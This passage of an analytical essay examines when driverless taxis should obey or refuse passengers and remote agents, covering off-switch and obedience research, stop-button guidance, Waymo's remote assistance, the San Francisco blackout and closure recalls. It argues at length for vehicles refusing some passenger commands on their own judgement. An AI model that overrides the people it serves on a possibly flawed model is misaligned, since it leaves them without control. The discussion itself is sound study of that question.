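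*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in how uncertain a robot should be about what a fallible human wants. A robot that is too sure has less reason to let the human switch it off, but designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is too unsure keeps deferring and is of little use. An automated taxi this unsure might ask for permission at every junction.

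The model needs two changes before it fits a taxi. First, U is the action's value to the human who holds the switch, so a cyclist counts only if that human cares about him. A vehicle should use the action's value to everyone affected. Second, the robot in the model is mainly unsure what the human wants, whereas the vehicle at the cones knows that its passenger wants to reach the airport but not whether the road is closed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do note that a human may recognise the robot's plan as disastrous because she knows a fact that it lacks.

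In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that uses a human's series of orders to infer what she values. It then does whatever scores best on its estimate, even if she ordered something else. They prove that with a correct model of the human, the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Unless she always gives the best possible order, it does strictly better, which requires it to disobey sometimes.

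This apparently strong support for refusal depends on the robot's model being correct. When Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out some features the human cared about, the robots disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than a blindly obedient one.

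A vehicle could wrongly refuse to drive off when a man is threatening its passenger. If its software represents road users, signs and travel time but not a threat from someone at the window, it will find no reason for her order to go, so it will classify the order as poor judgement and refuse.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect such gaps in its model. The robot obeys a person's first ten or so orders while checking how often they match the best choice under an estimate of what she wants based on a single order. If they often don't match, the model probably lacks something, and the robot should go on obeying. A taxi passenger may give only one order in a trip, so the vehicle couldn't run this check on her. The company could do something similar across its fleet by reviewing refused requests and counting how often the passenger turned out to be right.

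"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That advice assumes that the human and the robot share the same goals and that nobody else is harmed, so it is a good guide to requests that affect only the passenger. In the paper's two car examples, a car should give way when its owner takes over because it is driving too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident. The owner is asking for more caution, while the child has made the car less safe.

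### The arithmetic of "stop" and "go"

Two invented cases show why that difference matters. In both, stopping is worth 0 and the passenger decides whether the vehicle goes on. She judges the road correctly with probability p, both when it is safe and when it is not.

In the first case, the vehicle has found a probable closure. Going on is worth +10 if the road is open after all, which has probability 0.1, and −100 if it is closed, which has probability 0.9. Refusing to go on is worth 0. A passenger who never made mistakes would go on only when the road was open, so letting her decide would be worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. If she is right with probability p, letting her decide is worth 1 − 91 × (1 − p), which is better than refusing only if p is greater than 90/91, or about 98.9%.

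In the second case, the road looks clear. Going on is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −1,000 with probability 0.001, if the vehicle has missed a hazard, for an average of 8.99. A perfect passenger would stop the vehicle whenever there was a hazard, raising the average to 9.99, again a gain of 1. But her mistakes now do much less harm, because most of them only waste a good trip. If she is right with probability p, honouring "stop" is worth 9.99 − 10.99 × (1 − p), which beats 8.99 when p is above 90.9%.

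The gap is wider than those two percentages make it look. In the second case, obeying all her "stop" commands breaks even when only about 1 in 100 responds to a real hazard, whereas in the first case about 10 in 11 of her "go" commands have to be right for obeying them to break even.

This supports a rule that the passenger may stop the vehicle but may not force it to go. However, the rule holds only if stopping has almost no downside. The table shows how accurate the passenger has to be when stopping does have a downside, with the other numbers unchanged.

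| Cost of stopping | Accuracy needed to honour "go" at the probable closure | Accuracy needed to honour "stop" on the clear road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 90.9% |
| 10 | 97.6% | 95.3% |
| 20 | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| 50 | 88.2% | 98.4% |

If the harm from stopping is about 17, the vehicle should require the same reliability from a passenger who says "stop" as from one who says "go". Above 17, "stop" requires a more reliable passenger. The case for this rule therefore depends heavily on the actual harm from stopping, which varies with the road and the traffic behind. Stopping can also be very harmful to the passenger. If somebody is trying to drag her out of the vehicle, the harm from staying there might be 50, and the vehicle should be readier to accept her "go".

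The example also assumes that the passenger is equally accurate whether the right choice is to go or to stop. A passenger who is late for a flight probably chooses "go" wrongly more often, while a nervous one chooses "stop" wrongly more often. Haste therefore makes wrongly going, the worse error in the first case, more likely.

### Stop buttons

Industry guidance already gives passengers something close to this rule. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) recommends that driverless taxis have an emergency stop that passengers can always reach. Passengers judge what counts as an emergency. The consortium's examples include a fire in the cabin, threatened violence between passengers, and a collapsing bridge.

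When a passenger uses the stop control, the vehicle first looks for an immediately available place outside moving traffic. If there isn't one, it makes a controlled stop in its own lane. It may then switch on its hazard lights, warn passengers about passing vehicles, and wait until someone other than the passenger, such as the fleet operator, authorises it to move.

Because the vehicle may stop in a live lane, the consortium wants designs that discourage misuse, such as warning labels, careful placement, and a control that needs two separate motions. Each could also make the control harder to use for a passenger who has limited hand movement or is fighting off an attacker, and the consortium asks designers to consider accessibility. The vehicle should respond at once, for example by starting to slow down, so that the passenger knows the request has worked.

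The consortium leaves open whether a passenger should be able to cancel a stop she has started. Cancelling tells the vehicle to go, but this is fairly harmless while the vehicle is still moving, since the vehicle had classified the road as safe before she intervened. However, an attacker in the next seat could also cancel her stop.

A year later, a separate industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published fuller guidance in *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020). The consortium acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to balance passengers' control against unexpected effects in traffic. It recommended that every fleet-managed Level 4 or 5 vehicle have an emergency stop, an emergency call function, or both. A company could therefore follow the guidance by providing only a call button, in which case passengers would have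 to persuade someone to stop the vehicle.

ANSI (2020), the American standards body, reports that under the guidance, these features should be noticeably different from ordinary interruptions such as route changes, because otherwise someone who only wants a different drop-off point might trigger an emergency stop. Edward Straub, the consortium's director, compared the features to the buttons in an elevator, where riders don't control the elevator but can stop it and ask for help. The comparison explains the division of authority well, but it leaves out the risk that a stopped vehicle will be hit from behind.

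In its WardsAuto article *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the consortium also expects vehicles to handle driving problems and internal faults themselves. Letting passengers stop the vehicle would then be most useful for events its sensors can't detect, such as illness or violence. It can also help when the driving system has made an error it hasn't detected, as Elliot Slade believed had happened on the closed freeway.

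J3016 also allows a vehicle to refuse temporarily, by delaying the handover when a passenger wants to take the wheel. The delay should end as soon as the danger has passed, or it amounts to a permanent refusal.

When a passenger asks to stop, the EU and UN provisions on minimal risk manoeuvres leave the ADS some choice of where. A parking space is clearly better than the vehicle's own lane for a passenger who feels sick, but it is probably too far away if the cabin is on fire. The ADS therefore needs an indication of why the passenger wants to stop, or at least how urgently, which is a good reason to have separate controls for emergencies and ordinary stops.

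### Fixed limits in the cabin

Some refusals don't need any judgement from the vehicle. *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates cities in which language models drive cars and respond to simulated passengers. The simulator blocks opening a door or the trunk while the car is moving, and playing video while driving, whatever the passenger asks or the model decides.

A fixed limit like this is predictable, and a passenger can't talk the vehicle out of it. The door rule also works well with a stop command, since a passenger who needs to get out can stop the vehicle and then open the door. Without a reliable way to stop, the rule could trap her in a burning car.

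The video rule shows a weakness of fixed limits, which can easily remain in the software after the reason for them has gone. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent distraction, which makes sense when a human is driving, but a passenger in a driverless taxi does not need to watch the road.

The language model decides how to handle other unsafe requests. It can load a short guide on refusing politely, giving a clear reason and suggesting something safer. Yang and colleagues tested nine models on 112 tasks each, and the models loaded this guide in only 18 of the 1,008 model-task pairs. The simulated passengers may seldom have made dangerous requests, so the low count doesn't show that the models obeyed them.

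However, the scoring does little to encourage refusal. A refusal counts as resolving a request if the car really lacks the equipment, but the rubric gives no explicit credit for declining something that the car could do but shouldn't. Entering a closed road deducts 10 points out of 100 from the driving score, the same as changing lanes without signalling, whereas running a red light reduces the score to zero. A designer who tuned a model to this score would treat entering a closed road as a modest penalty and face the same problems as with weighted planners.

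In the simulation, cars that obeyed cautious passengers also risked finishing late. After a hard brake, one passenger asked the car to slow to about 25 kilometres an hour, and another wanted 20 in fog. When the team removed the passenger from the car under test, the share of trips completed on time rose from 48.2% to 59.8% for one model and from 50.0% to 63.4% for another. Requests for low speed appear to explain part of this. In about 40% of the tasks that the two models completed only without a passenger, the run with a passenger had included such a request, a matching speed command and a missed deadline. The deadlines normally allowed only 10 seconds more than a reference run, so a real passenger might be happy with the slower trip.

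### A statement as evidence

Briggs and Scheutz's robot refused a command to walk off an edge, and repeating the command changed nothing because it added no new information. The robot complied once the person promised to catch it. Its rule against walking off edges allows an exception when a fall wouldn't cause harm, so the promise gave it a reason to comply without being overruled.

A vehicle can treat what its passenger says in the same way. In the invented closure case, the road has a 10% chance of being open, and driving on is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 10/11, about 91%. Suppose the passenger says the crew has just reopened the lane, and that passengers in her position make this claim at 80% of open roads and 20% of closed ones. The claim is four times as likely if the road is open, so the odds that it is open rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a chance of about 31%. The vehicle should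 still wait, but it now has a good reason to look again.

Its cameras then find workers loading the last cones onto a truck. If that is 30 times as likely on an open road, the chance rises to about 93%, and the vehicle can go. Without the passenger's claim, the same sight would have raised it only to about 77%. She has changed the decision without having authority over it. (This assumes that she isn't just describing the same truck, in which case the vehicle would be counting one piece of evidence twice.)

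A passenger's "go" alone is weak evidence that the road is open, because a passenger in a hurry would probably say it either way. A claim is stronger evidence if it includes a detail the vehicle can check, such as which lane the crew has cleared.

Some statements change what is at stake but not the facts about the road. A passenger with chest pains has a stronger reason to arrive quickly, but her illness doesn't make the road any more likely to be open. Even if arriving were worth 500 instead of 10, continuing would have an expected value of 0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 100 = −40. The vehicle should find another route, call an ambulance, or ask someone who can confirm whether the road is closed.

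A vehicle needs little evidence to act on a passenger's demand to stop, unlike other demands. On a clear road, a 1% chance that the vehicle has missed a hazard is enough to justify stopping if stopping has no downside. The passenger therefore shouldn't have to explain why first, although an explanation may help the vehicle choose where to stop.

### What a good refusal contains

Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* that the phrasing of a refusal matters as well as the decision to refuse. The robot at the edge first answered that there was no support ahead, and later only that walking forward was unsafe. The first answer is better because it names a fact that the person can dispute or do something about.

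Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine's justification should explain its decision and show why it could not have decided otherwise, and that a refusal on safety grounds needs a safety analysis to support it. Few passengers will want to hear that analysis, so the vehicle can give them the main reason in a sentence and keep the details for the company or a regulator.

A useful announcement to the passenger who is late for her flight might be: "Cones appear to block this ramp. The next entrance adds about six minutes. You can also get out here or speak to an agent." The word "appear" signals that the vehicle could be wrong, which gives her a reason to mention anything she has noticed. She can use the time estimate to decide whether to phone the airline. If the vehicle said only "I can't do that for safety reasons," she could do nothing except repeat the order.

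The vehicle should offer only alternatives it can deliver. It shouldn't suggest getting out on a freeway shoulder or promise an agent who will take ten minutes to answer. It also has to explain early, since an explanation that begins as the vehicle passes the ramp is no help. If it must brake at once, it should brake first and explain afterwards.

Even a well-phrased refusal may leave the passenger unconvinced, and she may be right. The vehicle should then record what she said and keep the stop control available. It can also ask someone outside the vehicle, who may know whether the ramp is closed.

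## The case for leaving hard decisions to a remote person

Supporters of remote decisions want a trained person to settle unusual cases. Such cases may be new to the software, while an agent in an operations centre knows the traffic rules and, unlike the passenger, isn't in a hurry. For example, the agent may see at once through the vehicle's cameras that cones that seem to block a ramp belong to the next lane.

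Unlike a passenger, a remote agent also answers to the company, which can retrain her. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification as soon as she makes a mistake and retrains her before she returns. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, turns poorly handled requests into training simulations and dismisses agents who keep making errors. But agents still face some time pressure, because Waymo measures how long they take to handle requests as well as whether they handle them correctly.

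Most of these details come from letters that seven companies wrote in early 2026 to Edward J. Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who had asked how their remote staff work.

### One request from start to finish

The vehicle normally starts the request for remote help. Aurora's driverless trucks might send one at an unusual road closure, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). May Mobility's vehicles send one before doing anything outside their pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's vehicles may send one about an ambiguous scene as an extra check, even when the software could confidently proceed. Tesla's riders can also ask for help.

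Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The agent has not been watching the vehicle, so has to understand the scene from what it sends. Zoox's agents can see and hear what the vehicle's sensors pick up, and can see what it intends to do. Motional's agents get the outside cameras and sensors but no pictures or sound from the cabin, so they could check whether cones block a lane but not whether a passenger has chest pains.

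The agent may answer yes or no to a question about the scene, approve the vehicle's proposed plan, or suggest another one. In Motional's example of a blocked pick-up area, an agent might suggest two lane changes to get around the queue. Tesla's agents can also move the vehicle a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed, unlock its doors, restart its systems or change its destination.

The vehicle then checks the suggestion against its surroundings. In one of Waymo's published examples, a vehicle waits before following a suggested path because a cyclist is about to ride through it. May Mobility's software can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

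Often the scene has cleared by the time a remote agent's answer arrives, so the answer no longer matters. Waymo says in its letter that the average wait is "a matter of seconds" and that the vehicle resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. If nobody replies to an Aurora truck, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A Motional vehicle that loses its connection during a request goes to a minimal risk condition, and staff may drive out to it. Waymo's vehicles can keep driving without a connection until they find somewhere to pull over.

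### Advising the vehicle and driving it

Unlike an agent who only gives advice, a remote driver has to control the vehicle's speed and watch for cyclists using slightly delayed video. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a vehicle travels almost 9 metres at 65 miles an hour and 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour.

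Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort. An agent can take over when the vehicle is stopped or nearly stopped, and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a narrower tool for a vehicle stuck in the lane next to a freeway shoulder. An agent can prompt the vehicle to move forward at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

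Aurora built its trucks so that nobody can steer or brake them remotely, including hackers. But if the software can't find a way to move a truck out of a bad position, someone has to go to it.

### Who answers, and how fast

The table lists what the seven companies told Markey and his staff. The delay is the time a message takes to travel one way. It doesn't include the wait for an available agent or her thinking time.

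| Company | Where the agents work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from overseas (medians) | 2 mph tool, unused by February 2026 |
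| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | No |

Markey's office treats these differences in delay as a serious safety risk, though it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. If a vehicle has stopped and requested help, an extra tenth of a second because the agent is in the Philippines matters little when the answer takes several seconds. Delay matters more if the vehicle is still moving, because the agent may be looking at a gap that has already closed.

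The criticism of agents' qualifications seems stronger. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Waymo trains them in local road rules and sends complex events, such as collisions, to a team based entirely in the United States. But the meaning of a closure sign can depend on small differences in wording, and someone who has driven past "Road closed to through traffic" signs for years will probably read one more reliably than someone who learned about them in a course.

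Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. This ratio doesn't show that requests for help are rare, though Waymo presents it as a sign of how little the vehicles depend on people. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can give 8,400 an hour. At 400,000 trips a week, the fleet averages about 2,400 trips an hour, so the agents could answer more than three requests per trip.

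All seven companies declined to give Senator Markey a count of remote interventions. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but without the total, this change in share doesn't show whether its vehicles needed remote help less often.

### Technical supervisors in Germany and licensed operators in Britain

German law gives the remote person a more formal role. Under section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres to a technical supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them. The supervisor decides whether to approve one. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid white line, the vehicle stops, proposes crossing the line, and waits for the supervisor's decision.

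The technical supervisor must be a human being, not a company, and can deactivate the vehicle at any time. But the vehicle must check any manoeuvre she specifies, and if that manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition instead.

This is a neat answer to the problem of necessity, because it gives the decision to somebody who can explain it afterwards.

The German trigger is also narrower than Waymo's. Crossing a junction where the traffic lights have failed is lawful if the vehicle follows the remaining priority rules, so the failure alone wouldn't require the supervisor's release. However, the trigger works only if the vehicle detects that its next move would be unlawful, so a vehicle that misclassifies a closed lane as open won't request a release before entering it.

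Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when a vehicle travels without a user-in-charge, the company licensed to operate it is generally responsible for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations. Unlike German law, it doesn't require a person to approve each unlawful manoeuvre.

The duty to detect problems may be the most useful part. Waymo's agents wait for a vehicle to send a request for help, so they may never hear about one that makes a mistake without detecting a problem. An operator with a duty to find such mistakes wouldn't have to watch every vehicle all the time, but would need some other warning, such as an alert when a vehicle is inside a listed closure or when a passenger calls in alarm.

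### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reports that Waymo vehicles stopped mid-ride and that videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had programmed its vehicles to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the vehicles might still request confirmation of the safest choice from a remote agent. Waymo introduced these checks in its early days out of caution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger one, so many vehicles sent requests at once that agents fell behind, and vehicles waiting for answers added to the congestion.

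Waymo's vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In its account, the company didn't report how many vehicles stalled or needed people to move them. It eventually paused the service in the area, told the fleet to pull over and park, and brought vehicles back to depots in waves. Waymo told Fortune (2025) that it had completed most active trips by then.

The size of the backlog is slightly puzzling. Even if the vehicles had crossed all 7,000 signals within one hour and asked about every one, they would have sent about 117 requests a minute. Seventy agents who each took 30 seconds could answer 140 a minute. Waymo may have had fewer agents in December, or too few with the right certification. Answers may also have taken longer in heavy traffic, and stuck vehicles may have sent more requests. The power cut also hit cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi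 risk in emergencies* (2025), so some messages may have arrived late or not at all.

Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. That seems about right, although the software did send the questions. Waymo plans its staffing from requests by city and time of day and from forecasts of trips and mileage. That works when vehicles run into trouble independently, because their requests are usually spread out over time, but a power cut gives hundreds of vehicles the same problem at once.

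Waymo has since given its vehicles information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. As with a closure feed, the vehicle can combine this information with what its cameras show, so it has much less need for remote help.

### More agents or fewer questions

To illustrate what more staff would achieve, suppose 300 vehicles are driving in a blacked-out district. Each moving vehicle reaches a dark traffic signal every three minutes and asks for help at 30% of these signals. Twenty agents are available, and each takes a minute to answer a request.

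At first the vehicles send 30 requests a minute and the agents answer 20, so the queue grows by 10 a minute. A waiting vehicle can't reach another signal, so the growth slows as more vehicles stop. The queue stops growing when 100 vehicles are waiting, because the other 200 then send 20 requests a minute. The table compares this with two remedies, ignoring random bunching.

| Agents | Share of dark signals that prompt a question | Vehicles stopped at any moment | Average stop |
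|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 40 | 30% | 27 | 1 minute |
| 20 | 15% | 14 | 1 minute |

Halving the questions and doubling the staff both clear the backlog, but halving the questions leaves only about half as many vehicles standing. It prevents some stops entirely, while extra agents only shorten the wait. Keeping extra agents on duty also costs money on quiet days, so a company would probably have to call them in during an emergency. Zoox says it can bring in more agents, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of vehicles in service when its agents get too busy.

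The order in which remote agents answer vehicles also matters. A commentary by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the vehicle at the back of a line first doesn't help, because the ones ahead still block it. Somebody has to see the whole street and free the vehicles in the right order, which is hard if each agent deals with one vehicle at a time.

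Waymo's order to park the fleet was a better use of human judgement, because one decision covered every vehicle in the area. A manager could give such an order in the first few minutes of an emergency, before agents fall behind. She would need to know where the vehicles could park, or they might fill the bus lanes.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote person's answer can prevent a serious mistake or cause one, so it is hard to decide whether a vehicle should ask fewer questions. One official investigation has described a bad answer in detail.

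On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. It then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US federal accident investigator. The agent replied "No", and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

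The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American licence or saw outdated information because of a slow connection. Neither explanation fits very well, because the agent worked in Novi, Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter when the vehicle was stationary and the bus had its arms out before and after the agent answered.

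The vehicle can reject dangerous advice, but that didn't help either, possibly because a "No" is harder to check than a path. The vehicle can check a path against what it detects, such as a cyclist about to cross, but it had asked about the bus to get a person's reading of the signals. Once it accepted the answer that the signals were off, driving on appeared lawful.

A vehicle could instead treat the answer as evidence, as it should treat a passenger's claim. Suppose it estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", there is still about an 8% chance that the signals are active, which is far too high for driving past children. A second agent who independently said "No" would reduce that to about 0.1%, but this would mean more work for the agents. Alternatively, the company could bar the vehicle from passing a visible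 stop arm, whatever a remote agent answers.

This case doesn't show that software alone does better. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo that slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its arm. The report attributes this to a defect in the driving software. Waymo updated the software that autumn, but Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents came afterwards. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked.

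In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo what criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a vehicle may pass a stopped school bus. With clear criteria, an agent could check for the stop arm and the red lights separately before answering, rather than respond to a single yes-or-no question and risk missing one of them.

Remote staff have also been useful in ways that software can't easily match. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), an agent contacted the emergency services after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and later directed the vehicle to the kerb. Neither task required her to judge a traffic signal through a camera.

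### When nobody can reach the vehicle

Someone standing next to a stalled vehicle can move it without a working phone network, if the company has given them a way to. California's new manual override access for first responders helps with this, but it suits one vehicle blocking a fire engine better than dozens stalled across a city. During the power cut, police officers were already directing traffic at junctions by hand, and moving a robotaxi would have meant leaving a junction unattended.

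The vehicles therefore need to cope without a connection. Like the queue, the usual fallback of pulling over works well for one vehicle but not when a network failure cuts off hundreds, because they all need space at the kerb at the same time. German law requires a vehicle to go to a minimal risk condition when its radio link breaks, so a strict reading could stop a whole fleet when the city most needs clear streets. Waymo's approach of driving on to a suitable place seems better, provided that the vehicle can get through junctions where the traffic lights have failed without remote help.

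Senator Edward J. Markey is preparing a bill on where remote agents work, what qualifications they need, how long messages take, and what companies must report, according to a 2026 statement from his office. The reporting could show how often agents intervene. But a limit on message delay would have done little about the queue in San Francisco, where the problem was the wait for an agent. A more relevant standard would cover how long vehicles wait when hundreds request help at once, and what they do when no answer can reach them.

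Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A company could provide some of that proof by simulating a citywide power cut with its remote agents available, then repeating the simulation with their connections switched off and counting the vehicles that end up stopped in a traffic lane.

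## Can the vehicle tell that a road is closed? The record since 2025

A vehicle can stop for a closure, refuse to enter it, or send a question about it to a remote agent only if its software detects a problem. If the software classifies a closed lane as open, the vehicle drives in without contacting an agent. A passenger may notice the cones, as Elliot Slade did in May 2026, but some vehicles travel empty.

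The most detailed public evidence on such mistakes comes from the safety recalls that Waymo filed with NHTSA. Waymo owns all the affected vehicles and updates their software remotely, so each recall is mainly a formal notice of the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy. The stated causes are Waymo's own explanation of its mistakes.

### From Phoenix to the California ban

Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the vehicles did not recognise the signs. All six events involved pre-planned works, so a good closure feed could have kept the vehicles off those ramps even without sign recognition. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved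 how its vehicles received information about closures and responded to them.

Despite those measures, on 18 May seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that closed the lane next to theirs. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the following day, and its Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had Waymo's fifth-generation system and could use freeways without a driver.

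The remedy included new software that was supposed to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the vehicle when it might be inside one. The software also improved the response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo changed its procedures for spotting planned works and gave remote staff more ways to help a vehicle that had already driven into a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and finished the installation on 29 June. Freeway trips resumed first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, and Waymo added them in Austin in September.

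Vehicles then began entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the new recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo had changed its operating limits on 6 November, three days before the last three incidents, to reduce its vehicles' exposure to freeway closures. Either the new limits still allowed trips near some closures, or Waymo didn't know where all the closures were.

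California's DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. It cited three vehicles entering a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, apparently the events of 9 November, and an encounter with police on Interstate 280. According to CBS News, the department complained that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to provide evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. It may continue freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

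Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. As of 30 November it had no final remedy, and its interim remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways.

### A closure made of police cars

The Interstate 280 encounter happened on 6 November. The California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold traffic behind their patrol cars while somebody clears a hazard ahead, in this case debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a Waymo that approached the stopped line of cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually settled back into line. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder. (He also places the three cone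 entries a day before this encounter, but the recall dates put them three days after it.)

A traffic break is hard to recognize by almost any of the methods described earlier for closures. It has no cones, no worded sign and no fixed location, so a detector trained on work-zone objects would have little to find. No feed could have listed it in advance. The Highway Patrol told reporters that it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so officers did not warn the company either.

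The vehicle needed to infer other people's intentions. Software that represents the scene as lanes and obstacles can treat a row of stopped cars with a gap beside it as an obstruction to drive around. A human driver sees patrol cars holding everyone back and concludes that the gap isn't meant to be used. The public accounts don't establish which interpretation the Waymo's software had reached. It may have hesitated because it had partly classified the police cars as a reason to wait, or just because the gap was narrow.

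### Missing the closure and entering it anyway

In recall 26E035, Waymo says its vehicles entered construction zones because they failed to recognise them "and/or" because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These two causes need different repairs.

The Phoenix vehicles failed to recognize that the ramp was closed, so changing how they ranked closures against other dangers would not have kept them out. They needed better sign reading or better advance information.

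Better cameras wouldn't fix the second cause, because the software may correctly estimate that the lane is closed and still choose it. Suppose a truck drifts towards the vehicle from the left and the coned-off lane on the right looks empty. A planner that adds up penalties may move right, like the weighted planner in the earlier invented example. Sometimes that is the correct choice, because hitting a cone is better than hitting a truck. But Waymo called the priority inappropriate, in effect conceding that the hazards didn't justify the manoeuvre.

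The recall doesn't identify which of the two causes applied to each of the seven Bay Area vehicles, and perhaps Waymo couldn't tell. If the software estimated a 60% chance that the lane was closed and the vehicle entered it anyway, an engineer could fairly blame either the estimate for being too low or the planner for proceeding at 60%.

Waymo could separate recognition errors from ranking errors fairly cleanly by replaying the recorded scene in simulation, with the planner's input set to show the lane as certainly closed. If the simulated vehicle now stays out, the original mistake was in recognition. If it still drives in, the ranking is wrong, whatever the cameras detected. Waymo may well have done this, but for the eleven autumn events, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives only the company's explanation that a vehicle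 may enter a closed lane in "unusual circumstances".

Both recalls also describe a mistake the vehicle makes after it enters. The June recall concerns vehicles that enter a construction zone and "drive at speed", and the November recall concerns vehicles that enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. A missed sign or a drifting truck doesn't explain this very well, because by then the vehicle has passed the sign, the truck has gone, and there are cones on both sides and perhaps workers ahead.

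This mistake may matter most for the people in the lane. A worker 200 metres away has about 7 seconds to get clear of a vehicle travelling at 65 miles an hour, and about 18 seconds at 25. The remedy in the first version of the recall, which NHTSA received on 17 June, included better detection of when a vehicle is in a construction zone, and the later version added the reduction in speed. But detecting a hazard and slowing for it may not be enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's flooding recall, which involved vehicles that might slow for a flooded lane without stopping.

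### Dropping an instruction too early

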